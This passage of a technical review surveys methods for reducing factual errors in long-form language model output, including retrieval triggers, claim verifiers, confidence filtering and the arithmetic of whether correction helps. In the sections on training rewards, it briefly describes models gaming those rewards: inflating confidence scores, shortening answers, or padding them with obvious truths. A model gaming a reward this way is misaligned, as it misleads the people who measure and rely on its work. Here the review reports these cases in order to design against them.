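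Newer models can start searches on their own, but this did not help in Min, Zhang and colleagues' tests. GPT-5-chat got 37.7% of HotpotQA questions right without retrieval, 19.8% with its built-in web search, and 48.4% with QuCo-RAG. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so correct answers with different wording may have been marked wrong. The built-in tool also searched the open web, while QuCo-RAG searched Wikipedia, the source of the questions.

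Selective retrieval does not always save time either, because the model has to write a sentence twice if it triggers a search. Suppose a model takes one second to write a sentence and a search takes half a second. In a 20-sentence answer, searching before every sentence, using the previous sentence as the query, adds 10 seconds. If FLARE searches for eight of the 20 sentences, the eight searches and eight rewrites add 12 seconds. With these timings, FLARE is slower whenever more than a third of the sentences trigger a search. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 30% to 60% of sentences triggered one.

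### A working memory that checks every sentence

The surest way to catch confident errors is to check sentences regardless of the model's confidence. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EWE, a system from Meta that does this while the model writes.

EWE starts by retrieving passages for the user's question and storing the model's processed version of each in a separate unit of working memory. This lets EWE replace the oldest unit with new material without making the model reread the other units or the text written so far. When the model finishes a sentence, EWE searches for new passages and splits the sentence into claims. A verifier compares each claim with Google results. If a claim fails, EWE adds the evidence to the memory, deletes the sentence and has the model write it again.

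For Brekke, the model would write that she joined in 1959. However confident the model was in that year, the check would find the register, and the memory would contain the right year before the model got to her length of service.

The table shows VeriScore results for Llama-3.1-70B on four sets of prompts.

| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
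| One search | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| DRAGIN | 71.5 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 42.8 |
| EWE | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

EWE scored 0.9 to 5.9 points higher than a single search, while DRAGIN did no better than a single search overall. GPT-4o judged EWE's answers to be as helpful as the original model's, but it preferred the original model's answers to those written after a single search. With the 8-billion-parameter model, EWE's advantage over a single search shrank to 0.8–1.6 points. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a small model makes poorer use of the feedback.

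In EWE's ablations on 50 LongFact prompts, most of the improvement came from ordinary retrieval. The model scored 65.5 without retrieval and 72.5 with one search. Having EWE delete and rewrite failed sentences, without giving the model any of the checker's findings, brought the score to 73.0, and the best form of feedback raised it to 74.8. Telling the model which false claims to avoid often backfired, because it sometimes included the false claim with a note that it might be inaccurate.

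The choice of documents mattered more than the feedback. On LongFact prompts, EWE scored 67.9 with Wikipedia alone and 74.8 with Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. On two of the other three sets, adding the web pages lowered the score slightly. Making the memory too large also reduced precision, probably because outdated passages stayed in it too long.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried running the fact-checker when token probability was low or entropy was high. With a well-chosen threshold, either signal gave a higher score than checking at fixed intervals, with fewer checks. This is some evidence for confidence triggers, but the comparison covered only 50 prompts, and the best of several thresholds will tend to look good on the prompts used to compare them.

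A bigger problem with EWE's scores is that VeriScore grades its answers, and EWE uses VeriScore's own models to check sentences as it writes. The researchers had people label sentences from EWE and from a system that searches once before writing. VeriScore agreed with these labels about as well for EWE (a kappa of 0.65) as for the other system (0.61). This agreement is reassuring, but it is based on only 95 usable labels and doesn't measure how much more accurate EWE's answers are.

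### Searching again for weak claims

A system can also apply the trigger to whole claims. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes CoVe-RAG+, a pipeline for engineering documents that does this after a first draft. The system retrieves standards, design files and reports, and the model writes an answer from them. For each claim in the answer, the model writes a verification question, answers it from the documents and gives the result a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system retrieves more documents and answers the question again. It flags any claim that it still can't verify.

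This is a sensible way to limit searching, since a well-supported claim needs no second search. But it has the same weakness as FLARE. If the model confidently misreads a standard, the system won't look for more evidence.

Joseph reports FActScores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for ordinary RAG and 71.4 for the combined system. The advertised 28% improvement is relative to Chain-of-Verification, and the improvement over ordinary RAG is 17%. Five mechanical engineers also rated 100 answers, giving the combined system 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy and Chain-of-Verification 3.8. But Chain-of-Verification was run without documents, so the combined system's higher rating may be due only to its access to them.

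Neither result tests the trigger. Testing it would require running the same system with the second search switched off, or switched on for every claim, and counting the searches. Joseph reports no such comparison and does not give the threshold.

The FActScores also need an explanation because they match, to the decimal, three scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023 for biographies written by Llama 65B. Those scores were for the unchecked draft, the version checked with the draft in view, and their full method. Joseph's experiments used other models and engineering data, so the matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Until someone explains them, the scores should not count as evidence that the pipeline works.

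## Keeping only the claims the model is sure of

A model can leave out claims in which it has low confidence instead of searching for evidence. Systems built on this idea resemble extract-then-write, because the model first generates claims and then writes the answer from those in which it has high confidence. But the claims come from the model's memory, and its confidence replaces the verifier.

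### What a confidence score should mean

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence should be true. If only 60% of them are true, the model is overconfident.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the scores can separate true claims from false ones. Suppose an answer has ten claims, seven of them true. One model gives every claim a confidence of 70%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between the claims. Another gives the true claims 90% and the false ones 50%. Its scores are less well calibrated, but a threshold of 80% would remove exactly the three false claims. The first model's AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and the second's is 1.

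Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, derive where the threshold should be. If a true claim is worth u₁, a false one costs u₂, and p is the probability that the claim is true:

Keep the claim if p ≥ u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If a false claim does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for keeping a claim is 0.8. The rule needs calibrated scores, because an overconfident model will score too many false claims above any threshold.

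### Reasoning freely, answering selectively

Luo and colleagues' system is for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The training data starts with the model's usual reasoning and answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each step against search results, and a program labels the step reliable if the results support enough of them. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and removing or softening the rest. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer in one pass, without a search.

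For Hanne Brekke, the reasoning might label the claim that she graduated in 1954 as reliable and the claim that she joined the roads authority in 1959 as unreliable. The biography would then include only her graduation.

The researchers trained five models on 5,000 ELI5 questions and tested them on five sets of prompts, including biographies. The table shows averages for three of the models. Recall here is the approximate kind used in F1@K.

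| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 |

Llama's higher recall probably comes from extra training in general, because two competing training methods raised it further, to about 81%. Further training with a larger model as teacher brought Qwen3-8B's recall back up to 76.8% and lowered its precision by about one point.

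These figures may understate the loss of coverage. The trained Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter. Some of the missing text was presumably filler or false, but this kind of recall can also miss real losses. If K is 20, an answer that drops from 40 supported facts to 20 keeps a perfect recall score.

The labels seem to influence what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Training Qwen3-14B on the rewritten answers without the labels raised its average F1@K from 67.5 to 69.7, and including the labels raised it to 73.1. However, VeriScore both labeled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to write what VeriScore scores highly.

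Choosing which content to keep in an answer worked much better than refusing to answer. A version of Qwen3-14B trained to refuse when it was likely to be wrong scored only 44.2.

### A confidence score for every claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, which rates individual claims instead of reasoning steps. The model reasons about the question, lists atomic claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. A program removes claims below 0.8, and the model writes the answer from those that remain, with the scores attached.

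Liu and Wang trained a model with a single reward for making true claims and giving them accurate confidence scores, and about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were true, so giving nearly all of them high scores became an easy way to earn the reward.

They therefore trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples whose confidence scores another model has corrected using VeriScore's verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
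2. The model sees pairs of outputs that contain the same claims but different confidence scores, and learns to prefer the more accurate scores.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims but leaves the text that expresses confidence out of the update, so that the model doesn't unlearn its calibration.

The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's claims that are supported. The second row gives the results for the model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with a reward for factuality.

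| Version | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| CURE after stage 1 | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| CURE after stage 2 | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| CURE after stage 3 | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The biggest gain on biographies came from stage 2, which changes only the confidence scores, so most likely more false claims fell below the threshold rather than the model knowing more. If a model is calibrated, at least 80% of the claims that pass a threshold of 0.8 should be correct. CURE meets that standard on LongFact but not on biographies, where the model remains overconfident.

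The scores separate true and false claims only moderately well. Their AUC was about 0.67 on all three sets of test prompts, so a false claim scores higher than a true one about a third of the time. On biographies, the original model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUC of 0.69. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, CURE's accuracy on biographies was only 24.6%.

Liu and Wang report that CURE stays close to the original model's recall, and that users can raise the threshold to trade recall for accuracy without retraining. But they measured recall on FactRBench and accuracy on the other sets, so the comparison doesn't show how many true facts the biographies lost, where the threshold seems to have removed the most claims.

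### Rejecting doubtful sentences during writing

Both of those systems need special training. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead checks each segment as the model writes it. If a detector flags a segment as doubtful, the system discards it and has the model try again, so later text builds only on segments that passed.

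The detector uses semantic uncertainty, which measures whether the model's repeated attempts agree in meaning. If the model gives 1956, 1958 and 1959 as the year Brekke joined, the disagreement counts against the sentence. If it gives 1959 every time, the sentence passes even though the date is false. A new attempt might also pass by leaving the date out.

Li and colleagues report substantially fewer hallucinations on standard benchmarks, with answers at least as informative as before. The method can work with any detector, including one that searches the web. *Token-Guard* (2026) describes a related approach that scores tokens, combines the scores for each segment and repairs only the doubtful segments, so the model doesn't have to regenerate everything after them.

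How well rejection works depends on how often the model produces a true sentence. Suppose a detector rejects 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones. If half of the model's attempts are false, 18% of the accepted sentences will be false, after an average of 1.8 attempts each. If the model rarely knows the fact and 95% of its attempts are false, 81% of the accepted sentences will be false, after an average of 4.3 attempts each. Trying until something passes gives the detector more chances to make a mistake, so a system should limit the number of attempts and omit the sentence if none passes.

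### Using a verifier as a training reward

A claim verifier can also improve a model before anyone uses it by providing the reward in reinforcement learning. But rewarding precision alone encourages the model to say less. Suppose it could make four claims, with probabilities of being true of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Its expected precision is about 82% if it makes all four and 99% if it makes only the first, so the best strategy under this reward is a one-claim answer. Training doesn't always go that far. Chen and colleagues' precision-only reward reduced claims per answer only from roughly 52 to 43.

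CURE's third stage avoids the problem by adding up a score for each claim:

Reward = Σ (z − 0.6)

Here z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A true claim scores 0.4 and a false one scores −0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. If the constant were 1 instead of 0.6, a true claim would score 0, and adding claims could never raise the score.

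The Chinese company Baichuan trained its medical model with a fact-checking reward (Baichuan-M3 Team, *Baichuan-M3*, 2026). A small model splits each answer into claims, and a search agent labels them supported, refuted or uncertain using sources such as clinical guidelines. One round of training can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning. This removes about 85% of the searches, but the system can also treat two claims with slightly different drug doses as equivalent, which is a worrying mistake in medicine.

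The team found two ways for a model to exploit a simple penalty on the share of unsupported claims. It could write shorter answers, or it could pad them. If two of ten claims are false, adding ten obvious truths halves the error rate without correcting anything. The team therefore counts claims with similar meanings once and gives more weight to claims that closely match a sentence in the answer, which is meant to focus the penalty on central errors. The final reward is:

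R = R_task + λ × R_fact

R_task is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the answer meets a list of medical criteria. R_fact is minus the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. The weight λ is almost 0 when R_task is below 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and almost 1 above 0.95. Errors therefore carry little penalty until the medical answer is good, which removes most of the incentive to avoid them by saying little.

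| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning setting) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The reward roughly halved both kinds of unsupported claim and lowered the score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by 1.1 points, so the answers probably lost little of value. In a separate experiment, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations about as much but made the medical answers much worse. The team measured hallucinations with a stricter version of the verifier it had used for training, so any errors the two versions share would make the result look better than it was.

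### Dropping, hedging or marking a doubtful claim

A pipeline that finds a doubtful claim can drop it, hedge it or mark it for the reader. Dropping it is simple, but the reader can't tell that anything is missing. Hedging can mean adding a word such as "probably" or making the claim less specific. Making it less specific seems better when the doubt is about a detail. If Brekke joined earlier that decade, "Brekke probably joined in 1959" still gives the wrong year, while "Brekke joined in the 1950s" is true.

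Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, compared dropping claims with making them vaguer. GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, producing 11,705 claims. Their system wrote a less specific version of each claim and scored both versions against evidence. It kept the original if its score was high enough, used the vaguer version if only that one passed, and dropped the claim if neither did. The scores came from outside evidence and not just from the model's confidence, but a system that uses confidence alone has the same choice between dropping a claim and making it vaguer.

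| Policy | Claims in the final answers | Precision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Refuse whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Drop doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Make vaguer, or drop | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

The utility score gives 1 point for a supported claim in its original form, 0.6 for a supported vaguer claim, 0 for an omission and −1 for an unsupported claim. The published figures imply that the last policy kept about 260 vaguer claims that the dropping policy would have dropped, and that about 245 of them were supported. The overall gain is small because few claims were doubtful. But making claims vaguer would still score higher than dropping them if a supported vague claim earned only 0.1 points.

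Fitting the thresholds to the data mattered more. With fixed thresholds, the same system made too many claims vaguer and so reached a utility of only 0.852.

CURE's training examples also encourage vaguer claims. In an example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the model gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. At a threshold of 0.8, the answer includes only the second claim.

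Marking a doubtful claim keeps it intact and leaves the decision to the reader. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an interface that highlights doubtful words, sentences and relations in an answer and ranks them by how much they need checking. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people each checked one answer with U-Lens and another with each sentence simply labeled as having low, medium or high support. They had five checks per answer.

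Participants took 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the plain labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on correct content with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the plain labels. Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Both interfaces estimated support for a sentence in the same way, so much of the benefit probably came from showing people exactly what to check. This is a reason to doubt that confidence scores alone, like those CURE adds to its answers, are enough.

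Readers may assume that unmarked text is correct. One participant said that if U-Lens hadn't marked a false sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried that following the marks fragmented their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole answer.

The best way to handle an uncertain claim depends on what the reader needs. A pipeline can drop a minor detail or make a date vaguer if the exact year doesn't matter. But a vague drug dose is useless and leaving it out may be dangerous, so the pipeline should mark the gap or look up the dose.

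### The fact that is still missing

Filtering by confidence can remove 1959 from Brekke's biography but can't replace it with 1956. Luo and colleagues also ran their models with retrieved documents, which shows how much this limitation matters. The table gives F1@K on biographies.

| Model | Original | Selective answers | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 49.7 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
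| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 | 54.7 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 88.3 |

On biographies, retrieval helped about three to five times as much as selective answering, because small models don't know many facts about most people. The difference was smaller on the general questions in the Fava set, where Qwen3-8B scored 73.4 with selective answering and 73.2 with retrieval. Adding selective answering to retrieval still raised biography scores by two to seven points, so it also seems to help a model decide what to use from its sources.

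Filtering by confidence also fails when the model has learned something false. The Baichuan-M3 Team found signs that the trained model internally treated 44.9% of its refuted claims as true. The team concludes that most of the remaining errors are of this kind, though 44.9% is less than half. A threshold on the model's own confidence is unlikely to catch many such errors.

When confidence in a claim is low, a pipeline with access to sources can search them, and drop or hedge the claim only if the search finds nothing useful.

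## Calculating whether correction removes more errors than it adds

A pipeline that corrects a draft fixes some wrong claims and spoils some right ones. Spoiling 3% of the right claims hardly matters if one claim in five was wrong, but in a draft with very few errors, it can mean that correction adds more errors than it removes.

### Where the remaining errors come from

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues give a formula for the share of claims that are wrong after correction:

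e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

- e₀ is the share of claims that are wrong before correction.
- r_d is detection recall, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags.
- r_p is repair success, the share of those flagged wrong claims that the reviser makes right.
- φ is the share of right claims that the verifier flags by mistake.
- ρ is the share of those mistakenly flagged claims that the reviser makes wrong.

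A wrong claim stays wrong if the verifier misses it or the reviser fails to fix it. Both steps succeed with probability r_d × r_p, so a share of 1 − r_d × r_p of the wrong claims remains. A correct claim becomes wrong if the verifier flags it and the reviser then introduces an error, which happens with probability φ × ρ. The formula adds the wrong claims from these two groups.

Suppose r_d is 0.8, r_p is 0.9, φ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.3. The pipeline then fixes 72% of wrong claims and introduces errors into 3% of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, 56 stay wrong and 24 of the 800 correct claims become wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 8%. If only 20 are wrong, about 6 stay wrong and about 29 of the 980 correct claims become wrong, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.5%.

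*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same accounting to any model call that changes an answer. If 75% of answers are right at the start, the call raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 3 times the share of right answers it spoils. If 95% are right at the start, the ratio has to be more than 19, so a call that spoils over 5.3% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

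The effect of correction depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, as two results from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show. Zhang had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers without new evidence. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers but made only 5% of its right ones wrong. The smaller model's accuracy still rose by 25.5 points while the larger model's fell by 1.1, because 83% of the smaller model's answers had been wrong at the start, compared with 11% of the larger model's.

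The formula counts every claim as either right or wrong, so it misses some damage. In the cardiology experiment, Masimov and colleagues found 11 claims that were medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the reviser typically weakened them until the verifier stopped flagging them. The formula also assumes that only flagged claims change. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must have fixed many that it hadn't flagged. If a reviser can rewrite the whole text, an evaluator has to compare every claim before and after revision.

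### Measuring detection and repair in chemistry

Polat and colleagues tested their formula with 528 prompts about chemicals and materials. A program picked out claims about properties such as molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), then checked them against physical rules and databases such as PubChem. If a claim failed, the system gave the model the reference value and had it rewrite that part. Otherwise it inserted nothing.

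Across four models, this reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%, counting only formulas the program could read. Detection recall was 82% and repair success was 97%. With these rates, and ignoring spoiled claims, the equation for remaining errors predicts a share of 4.5%.

The system inserted reference values 3.2 times less often than one that did so for every prompt. This reduction is less useful than it sounds because, over the whole study, correction took 1.75 model calls per prompt instead of one, and about 59% of the checks used a database or reference table. Retrieving reference values for every prompt was also more accurate for formulas. When the researchers looked up every compound in PubChem before the model answered, only 0.2% of the formulas were wrong.

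Correction was more useful for formation energies. Looking up each material in advance found a value for only 23% of them and didn't reduce errors, while correction reduced the share of wrong values from 31% to 24%. The gain was small because the verifier caught only 19% of the errors. Correcting all of those would still have left about 25% of the values wrong.

Repair was consistently easier than detection. It succeeded in 80% to 97% of flagged cases, depending on the type of claim, while detection recall ranged from 19% to 94%. The results for formulas also varied by model:

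| Model | Formulas wrong before correction | Formulas wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

The changes for the first two models were too small to be statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had almost nothing to fix. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got half of its formulas wrong but gained nothing, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the program couldn't read, so detection recall was close to zero.

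When a model makes no errors, correction can only add them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both gave all 35 physical constants correctly, but after correction their scores were 97% and 94%. These drops could be due to chance, but the researchers traced the harm to a reference value that used an outdated convention, and the harm disappeared when they updated the reference.

Detecting more errors didn't help when the detector supplied no facts. The researchers added a second detector that asked the model the same question eight times and flagged inconsistent answers. It raised detection recall on formation energies from 19% to at least 94% where the program could read the values, but the error rate didn't fall. The detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. It also gave the model no reference value, so the model often replaced one wrong number with another. *Decomposing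 LLM Self-Correction* reports a similar gap for GPT-3.5, which detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. Detection is therefore the main bottleneck only if the reviser also receives the right fact.

A reference can also be correct but unsuitable for the claim. A simple check of band gaps, which affect how well a material conducts electricity, raised 116 flags, 107 of them false. The models had given experimental values, while the database contained calculated ones, which are typically lower. Once the researchers accepted either kind of value, the measured error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

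A pipeline that acted on those flags would probably have changed many correct values to wrong ones, because the models readily accepted the values they received. This readiness makes r_p high when the reference is right, but it also makes ρ high when the reference is wrong or doesn't match the claim. Telling a reviser to follow the evidence more closely may raise both.

Correcting claims doesn't necessarily improve the answer the reader needs. The researchers wrote 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a formula or an energy, such as calculating a compound's molar mass. Accuracy went from 83% to 80% after the underlying claims were corrected, a difference that could be due to chance. Of 205 audited flags, 203 concerned claims irrelevant to the answer. Accuracy rose to 90% when a program also calculated the final value and gave it to the model if the model's answer differed.

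### The break-even rule

Guo and colleagues use similar accounting to decide whether a draft is worth correcting. They list the facts that a complete answer should state, and call the share that is missing or wrong m. If a revision recovers a share f of those facts and damages a share d of the facts that were already right, the expected change in the share of correct facts is:

G = m × f − (1 − m) × d

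The revision breaks even when G is zero, so m × f = d − m × d. Moving the terms with m to one side gives m × (f + d) = d, and therefore:

m* = d / (f + d)

Correction should help, on average, when a draft's error rate m is above the break-even rate m*. In the earlier example, f is r_d × r_p, or 0.72, and d is φ × ρ, or 0.03, so m* is 0.03/0.75, or 4%. This is why the draft with 20% errors improved and the draft with 2% got worse.

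This rule gives equal weight to damaging a correct fact and correcting a wrong one. Zhang's version adds a weight, λ, for the harm of a new error and subtracts a penalty for the extra computation. With the weight alone, the break-even point becomes λd / (f + λd). If a new error counts four times as much as a fix, the break-even point in the example rises from 4% to about 14%. A pipeline for medical answers might need such a weight, since a doctor may have relied on the correct statement.

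### Calibrated Answer Repair

Guo and colleagues built a system called Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR) around the break-even rule. It works on financial questions that a model answers from supplied documents. After the model drafts an answer, a second model call checks for five kinds of error, such as an omitted fact or a figure attached to the wrong year. A regression model uses the results to estimate m for that draft. If the estimate is below m*, the system returns the draft unchanged.

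Otherwise, another call receives a specific check to make and a pointer to the relevant passage, sentence or calculation. It may either add at most 80 tokens or replace at most two pieces of text covering no more than 20% of the draft. A program rejects an edit if it can't find the text to be changed or if the edit cites a passage that doesn't exist.

The researchers tested CAR on three financial benchmarks with three open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which required facts each answer stated before and after revision, and agreed with human labels on 91.8% of 400 decisions. The methods compared included Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), which answers its check questions without seeing the draft, and RARR, which makes small edits based on evidence. All the methods started from the same drafts and documents.

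| Method | Missed facts recovered (f) | Correct facts damaged (d) | m* | Calls after the draft | Tokens after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% | 1.00 | 3,417 |
| Three checks and a vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 36% | 3.00 | 10,467 |
| CoVe | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 4.00 | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% | 3.58 | 8,240 |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | n/a | 1.54 | 5,343 |

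The m* column is calculated from the published rates. CAR has no comparable value because its rates include drafts that it left unchanged by design. All the rates are averages over nine combinations of benchmark and model, so the break-even point for any one combination may be quite different.

Even so, on average, a generic check helps only if the draft misstates or omits more than 45% of the required facts. If the draft misstates or omits 20%, a generic check would lower the share of correct facts by 3.7 points and CoVe by 1.5, while RARR would raise it by 0.8. On FinQA, the benchmark of numerical questions, generic checking lowered accuracy for all three models by 0.4 to 0.5 points, while RARR raised it by 2.1 to 3.0 points and CAR by 2.8 to 3.7.

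CAR's clearest advantage over RARR is that it used 35% fewer tokens. It also used 55% fewer than CoVe, but 56% more than a single generic check. CAR saves tokens by running one diagnostic call on every draft and a repair call on only 54% of them. Its accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than RARR's in eight of the nine combinations, and slightly lower in the ninth.

The thresholds CAR used were high, averaging 40%, 44% and 54% on the three benchmarks. The researchers set them by repairing every draft in a separate set of calibration questions. On FinQA, these repairs damaged 8.1% of the correct facts and recovered only 6.8% of the missed ones.

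These calibration rates don't fit well with the test results. Repairing every calibration draft recovered an average of 10.8% of missed facts, but in the test CAR recovered 14.6%, even though it left almost half of the drafts unchanged and so could recover nothing from them. The two sets contain different questions, and the calibration trials assigned checks at random, which may have made repair look worse than it is in normal use. If so, the thresholds were too high, and CAR may have left some drafts unchanged that it could have improved.

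Harmful revisions are hard to predict. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 25,870 short questions from memory and then revised its answers using Wikipedia passages. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 9% to 13% of all answers and turned about 3% from right to wrong. In one case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The passage confirmed this, but the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentioned.

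A model trained to decide when to revise kept at least 94% of the fixes but allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful changes, so accuracy was only 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than when revising everything. Choosing between the draft and a new answer written directly from the passages added about two more points. Writing a new answer from the evidence is therefore also worth testing, though the result may not carry over to long answers, where a complete rewrite puts more correct content at risk.

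### Measuring the rates for a new pipeline

The first step is to label a sample. A team can take recent drafts of the kind the pipeline will handle and run correction on all of them. Human reviewers, rather than the pipeline's own verifier, then judge every claim in the original and corrected drafts without knowing which version they are reading.

The team needs both labels for each claim because overall accuracy doesn't show how much harm correction did. Reitich cites a published test in which GPT-4's score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. GPT-4 may have fixed nothing and spoiled 8 correct answers, or fixed all 9 wrong answers and spoiled 17 correct ones.

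The second step is to estimate f and d. Suppose 50 of 500 claims in the sample are wrong. Correction fixes 30 of them and spoils 18 of the 450 right ones. Then f is 60%, d is 4% and m* is about 6%. The error rate falls from 10% to 7.6%, so correction helps on this sample.

Those figures come from so few claims that f could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and d from 2.5% to 6.2%. m* is about 3% under the most favorable combination and about 12% under the least favorable, which is above the actual error rate. Errors also tend to cluster within an answer, which adds to the uncertainty. The sample therefore needs enough wrong claims as well as enough claims overall.

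Small counts can produce misleading rates of zero. Reitich adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so if correction makes none of 20 right claims wrong, the estimate of d is 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

Different kinds of text may need separate estimates. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 points when the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same. When the test contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for rates estimated separately for each level.

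If correction does too much harm, measuring φ and ρ separately shows whether to improve the verifier or the reviser. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models reviewed their own answers and made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized something correct.

False-alarm rates can vary widely between verifiers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 tools for finding invented citations and found that they flagged between 4% and 70% of valid citations. When GPT-5.1 could search citation databases, it caught 97% of bad citations instead of 84%, but it also flagged 48% of valid ones instead of 41%.

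The third step is to decide whether to correct every draft, none of them, or only some. A system that selects drafts should have to beat both correcting all of them and correcting none on a new sample. In Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered one Qwen model's accuracy on reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. Revising every answer raised another Qwen model's accuracy on causal reasoning from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision gained nothing. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm that the questions used to test the selection systems were separate from the data used to build them.

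If the estimated error rate is close to m*, the team can send flagged claims to a person instead of rewriting them automatically. The decision also depends on the weight λ. In the example with 500 claims, weighting each new error twice as heavily as each fix would raise m* to about 12%, and the team would leave the drafts alone.

The last step is to limit what the reviser can change, because f and d depend on how it edits. Guo and colleagues removed CAR's features one at a time:

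| Version | FinRank, Qwen3-14B | FinQA, Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft without revision | 31.1% | 70.2% |
| Full CAR | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Repair every draft | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| No pointer to the relevant text | 28.9% | 70.3% |
| No limit on edits | 27.4% | 69.0% |

Without the edit limit, accuracy was lower than if the system had left every draft unchanged. The FinRank test has only 135 questions, so its exact differences are uncertain, but removing the limit also reduced accuracy the most on the 1,147 FinQA questions.

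Deleting unsupported text is another way to limit edits. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), all three judge models flagged fewer hallucinations after deletion than after rewriting. But in one example, deletion removed a supported prison term along with an unsupported date. The judges' estimates of how much rewriting reduced hallucinations also varied widely, from 1.5 to 28 percentage points. A team that compares edit limits should therefore use the same human labeling procedure throughout, and estimate f and d again whenever it changes the limit, the verifier or the reviser.

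## Which tasks and models benefit

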